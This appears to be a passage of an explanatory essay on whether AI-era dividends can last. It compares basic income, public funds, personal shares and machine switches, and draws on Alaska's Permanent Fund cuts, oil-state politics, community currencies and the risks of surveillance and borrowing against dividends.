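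## Who can reduce or stop the dividend

The island's council can feed the 99 by taxing the factory, but only as long as it can make the owner pay. A payment is durable if recipients can keep receiving it even when the people who fund it would prefer to stop.

### From gifts to switches

Trammell and Ho order proposals for sharing the gains from AI according to how much control each gives citizens over the machines. In the small economy, any of these proposals could pay each person the missing 4 a year.

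| Arrangement | What recipients control | How the 4 a year could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners stop giving |
| Basic income | Votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms | The legislature repeals it, or the firms move away |
| Public fund | The same votes, plus the state's say as a shareholder | The legislature spends the money on something else |
| Shares owned by each person | Their own votes as shareholders | The state seizes the shares, managers hold back profits, or recipients sell |
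| Shares plus a switch that turns off some machines | The machines themselves | Somebody disables the switches |

A public fund improves on a tax-funded basic income because a firm that moves abroad may escape a tax but still owes its shareholders dividends. Personal shares go further because the money reaches people without going through the legislature. But Trammell and Ho note that there is more than one kind of control. A fund that votes half of a company's shares as a block can replace the board, while a hundred people with half a percent each may never agree on whom to vote for.

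Trammell and Ho admit that the switches might sound cartoonish, and include them to show what direct control would mean. A worker who earned 6 a year before automation could withhold labour worth 6 by going on strike. Someone who could switch off a hundredth of the machines could withhold 8. But a blackmailer or hacker could get control of a switch, and stopping a power station can kill people. Owners would also have a strong reason to build new machines without switches, so the state would have to inspect them, and the citizens' check on the state would depend on the state's own inspectors.

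### Bargaining power without wages

The case for more than a basic income starts from the reasons governments look after people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and administration, and that this dependence may have protected people more than elections have. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend the vote. If machines bring in the revenue and do the policing, those reasons weaken. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines would remove that check.

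Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people less well than countries with more varied economies. In The Intelligence Curse, they suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

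In the small economy, a tax on half of all profits takes 40 a year from each owner. If an owner carried out a threat to leave with the machines, the state could lose enough to pay ten people's dividends, whereas it would save 4 a year if a non-owner left.

Trammell and Ho reply that this may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the old. They also explain that owners might go on paying because each taxpayer helps to fund the courts and inspectors who pursue the others, so anyone who stops paying alone gets caught.

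Social Security, the US state pension, is good evidence that a dividend could last even if the government were legally free to end it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to Social Security, so Congress could cut it at any time, yet the monthly payments have continued since 1940. But the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old, and many would otherwise have to support their parents. An automation dividend would lack this source of support, because the owners of automated factories have little reason to expect to need it.

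Dividend recipients would have the advantage of numbers. Pensioners defend their benefits well even though they are a minority of voters, and non-owners in the small economy have 90 of the 100 votes. Those votes can protect the dividend only if courts and police enforce the result on the ten owners.

Oil-funded governments need little tax from their citizens, and they vary enormously in how well they provide for them. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, kept the same autocrat for decades, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute welfare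 spending like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt.

Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. This supports Trammell and Ho's optimism about countries that already have working courts and elections, but is much less encouraging for other countries. It also suggests setting up a dividend before the profits arrive. Hertz (2026) makes the same point about AI fortunes, arguing that owners rarely volunteer to share wealth once they have secured it.

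These oil states all needed human soldiers, so they can't show how a government with automated forces would behave. Drago and Laine expect cheap autonomous drones to make revolt a much weaker threat. They also concede in The Intelligence Curse that cultures and institutions are very slow to change, so a government with an incentive to neglect people won't necessarily act on it.

### Alaska's dividend since 2016

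Alaska is the best example of what happens to a dividend when a state needs the money for something else. For more than three decades, the state followed a formula described in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The Permanent Fund's managers added up five years of net income, took 21% of the total, and sent half of that to residents in equal shares.

In 2016, with oil revenue down and a large budget deficit, Alaska's legislature approved the usual transfer for the dividend, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, leaving $695.65 million, and each eligible resident received $1,022. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it met in July and did not hold one.

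State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 constitutional amendment that created the fund also allowed a law to send its income to residents automatically. The court disagreed in August 2017, holding that the amendment set aside the oil money going into the fund but not the income it earns. The legislature must therefore approve each year's dividend, and the governor may veto it.

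Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). The plaintiffs complained that governors and legislators could now both ignore the dividend law (Juneau Empire, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*). Governors and legislators have ignored it every year since. The formula is still law, and it would have paid about $3,800 in 2025, when residents got $1,000 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since then.

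The 2026 budget shows how widely proposals for the yearly dividend now vary. *First the House budget had no PFD* (Sabbatini, 2026) describes a February draft with no dividend, which legislators called a placeholder. On 1 April a state House committee voted 6–5 for the full formula amount, more than $3,650 per recipient. That would have cost $2.47 billion, mostly from a savings reserve that only a three-quarters vote in both chambers can open. The committee's leaders said there were not enough votes to open it. The House then passed a $1,500 dividend (*Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, KMXT, 2026). In May negotiators settled on $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, which fitted within a budget that needed only a simple majority (Sabbatini, 2026).

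Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the formula amount in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it each time. Legislators have also failed to agree on a replacement formula that would give dividends a quarter of the yearly withdrawal from the fund, according to the Juneau Empire. The fund pays for 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year, according to Chilkat Valley News, so a larger dividend means either less money for schools or a tax.

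Alaska has no state income tax, and cutting the dividend is one way to avoid having one. The cut takes the same amount from everyone. In 2025 a family of four received $11,200 less than the formula would have provided. That is 28% of a $40,000 income but 2.8% of a $400,000 income, so well-off families have good reason to prefer a smaller dividend to an income tax.

Voters have had some influence. Chilkat Valley News reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, though high oil prices also helped in 2022 and 2026. The payment has never fallen below $992 since the veto. Being a majority has protected Alaskans much better against losing the dividend altogether than against cuts to it. Most of them still earn wages, and a cut of nearly three quarters would do far more harm to people living on the dividend.

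### Who can change a currency's rules

When a state creates the money for a dividend, its legislature or central bank can stop the dividend, just as it could stop a basic income. With the Ğ1, Circles and WLD, people outside the state make that decision.

In the Ğ1, volunteer developers write an update, discuss it among themselves and submit it to the smiths, the members whose computers add blocks to the ledger. Duniter rejected the elaborate online voting used by some other blockchains because it did not suit a small, closely linked and mostly non-technical community and because it hides money's influence on software development. Version 2 added a technical committee. In October 2025, a thread on the Duniter forum proposed letting a third of the committee approve commands that run with full authority over the ledger. *Plan de communication*, a leaflet for members, promises that the smiths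 keep the final decision whatever the procedure.

At most a few dozen of the Ğ1's more than 6,000 members have a direct role in setting its rules. They would find it hard to abuse this power because they live among the people they would be cheating. Unlike citizens who object to a national budget, members who disliked a change could also copy the old ledger and carry on, as long as enough sellers went with them.

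Circles has a fixed payment, but its builders changed the terms during the Berlin pilot and later replaced the software. Members can also lose their income without any change to the code. In the design by Köppelmann and colleagues, every account can withdraw its trust at any time, which is how the network isolates cheats. The same mechanism could also isolate someone after a divorce or a quarrel in a small town, and that person would go on creating 24 units a day that nobody accepted.

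Holders of WLD have the least say. The World Foundation, a Cayman Islands company without shareholders, decides how many tokens to give verified people. World plans to involve both token holders and verified people in its governance, but votes in proportion to tokens would not help recipients much, because Eightco's 302 million tokens would outvote six million people who held 50 each. Governments can also interfere, as Brazil did when it banned payments for new iris scans.

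All of these currencies are close to philanthropy on Trammell and Ho's scale, because the people who supply the goods can stop whenever they like. Members of the Ğ1 and Circles have much more control over issuing money than citizens have over a central bank, but that doesn't give them control over the suppliers.

### What fixed code protects

Supporters of these currencies value rules that politicians cannot rewrite, and code can fix some limits and targets for issuing money. Circles fixes the number of units each person creates, the Ğ1 steers each dividend towards a fixed share of the average balance, and World caps the total number of tokens for fifteen years.

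Code doesn't fix how much bread a unit of currency buys. If half of the bakers who accept a currency stop accepting it, half as much bread is for sale in that currency, and the price of bread roughly doubles with no change to the code. The price of WLD fell by 88% between July 2023 and November 2026 without a vote, a larger drop than any cut Alaska's legislature has made to the state's dividend.

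A programmer could link the payment to a price index, so that each person received more units when prices rose. But if prices rose because fewer sellers accepted the currency, the extra units would push prices up again and trigger another increase in the payment. Social Security payments also rise with consumer prices, which works because Congress can tax people to fund the increase.

### Money that a government can watch or restrict

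A state that pays a dividend can change the amount. If it also runs the accounts that receive the money, it could see what each person buys, make the money expire, as Shenzhen did, limit it to certain shops, or stop one person's payment.

Governments already restrict how people use ordinary money. From 2016 Australia put 80% of some people's benefits on a card that could not be used for alcohol or gambling, and ended the scheme in 2023 after a change of government. In 2022 Canadian banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to a truckers' protest, under emergency powers and without court orders. A central bank digital currency would let officials do the same with a single instruction, instead of asking each bank.

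The ability to cut off individuals weakens the protection that recipients get from their numbers. A general cut angers 90 of the small economy's 100 voters, while a cut aimed at one protest organiser angers that person and a few friends. People with wages or savings could still eat while they appealed, but someone who lived on the dividend might give in within a week. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could help states predict and shut down unrest, and a record of everyone's spending would be useful for that.

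The law and the design of the currency can reduce the danger. Parliament could require a court order before anyone stopped a payment, and the system could use zero-knowledge proofs, like those World uses, so that the state knew a person had been paid but not what they bought. Paying part of the dividend in banknotes would also help. But a government that no longer cared about its citizens could repeal the law and replace the software.

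Private issuers have similar powers. Circle can freeze the USDC at any address, and did so in 2022 when the US government sanctioned a service that hid the origin of payments.

### Credits for a company's own service

A company that paid people in credits for its own AI would control both the payment and the only business that had to accept the credits. Suppose each person gets 1,000 credits a month and a question costs one credit. If the company starts charging two, it halves the value of everyone's income. It could also send credit users to a weaker model or forbid them to sell unused credits.

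American mining companies did something like this until the middle of the last century, paying workers in tokens that only the company's store accepted at full value, though the miners could at least buy food there. Weeks argues in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that people who receive a government cheque are citizens, while people who receive a company allowance are customers, because voters can replace the people who set the cheque.

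Defenders could answer that a customer can leave a bad company much faster than a voter can remove a bad government. That reply is strong if people can choose among several companies' credits, but it fails if their main income is credits from one firm.

The credits would also give the company political protection. If 100 million people relied on them, a government that wanted to tax the company, break it up or shut down a dangerous model would first have to explain how it would replace their income. A law requiring every AI company to hand over a share of its capacity would be safer than a voluntary scheme because no company could withdraw its share alone, but recipients would then depend on the legislature again.

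### Selling or borrowing against a share

Recipients can also end their own dividends. Russia's vouchers showed how quickly people who need cash will sell their shares. A ban on sales does not stop them from borrowing against their future dividends. If someone in the small economy owns machines that pay 4 a year and borrows 20 at 15% interest, the whole 4 goes to the lender each year for almost ten years. If the loan were 27, the yearly interest would be slightly more than 4, and the borrower would never pay it off.

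Lenders would be keen to make loans against a dividend, because the payment arrives whether or not the borrower finds work. Trammell and Ho mention that a government could restrict borrowing against a basic income, as the United States already does for Social Security. Alaska shields only a fifth of its dividend from most creditors.

A complete ban on borrowing against the dividend could stop someone from training as a nurse or buying a van for a business, because they may have nothing else to offer a lender. A state could instead allow loans against the next year's payment only, which would limit the debt to about 4 in the small economy. It could not easily stop informal deals, like those on Idena, in which a person hands over each payment as it arrives.

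Alaska also has a long-running example of shares that people can't sell. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations, with about 80,000 people as shareholders. It banned sales of the shares for twenty years. As the ban neared its end, many shareholders feared that poor families would sell and outsiders would take control of the land, so in 1987 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

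The shares have remained under Native ownership, but the settlement gave none to people born after it became law. They have to inherit shares or persuade their corporation to issue new ones, which only some corporations have voted to do. The legislature can cut the Permanent Fund dividend in any year, but that dividend goes to every eligible resident, including newborns.
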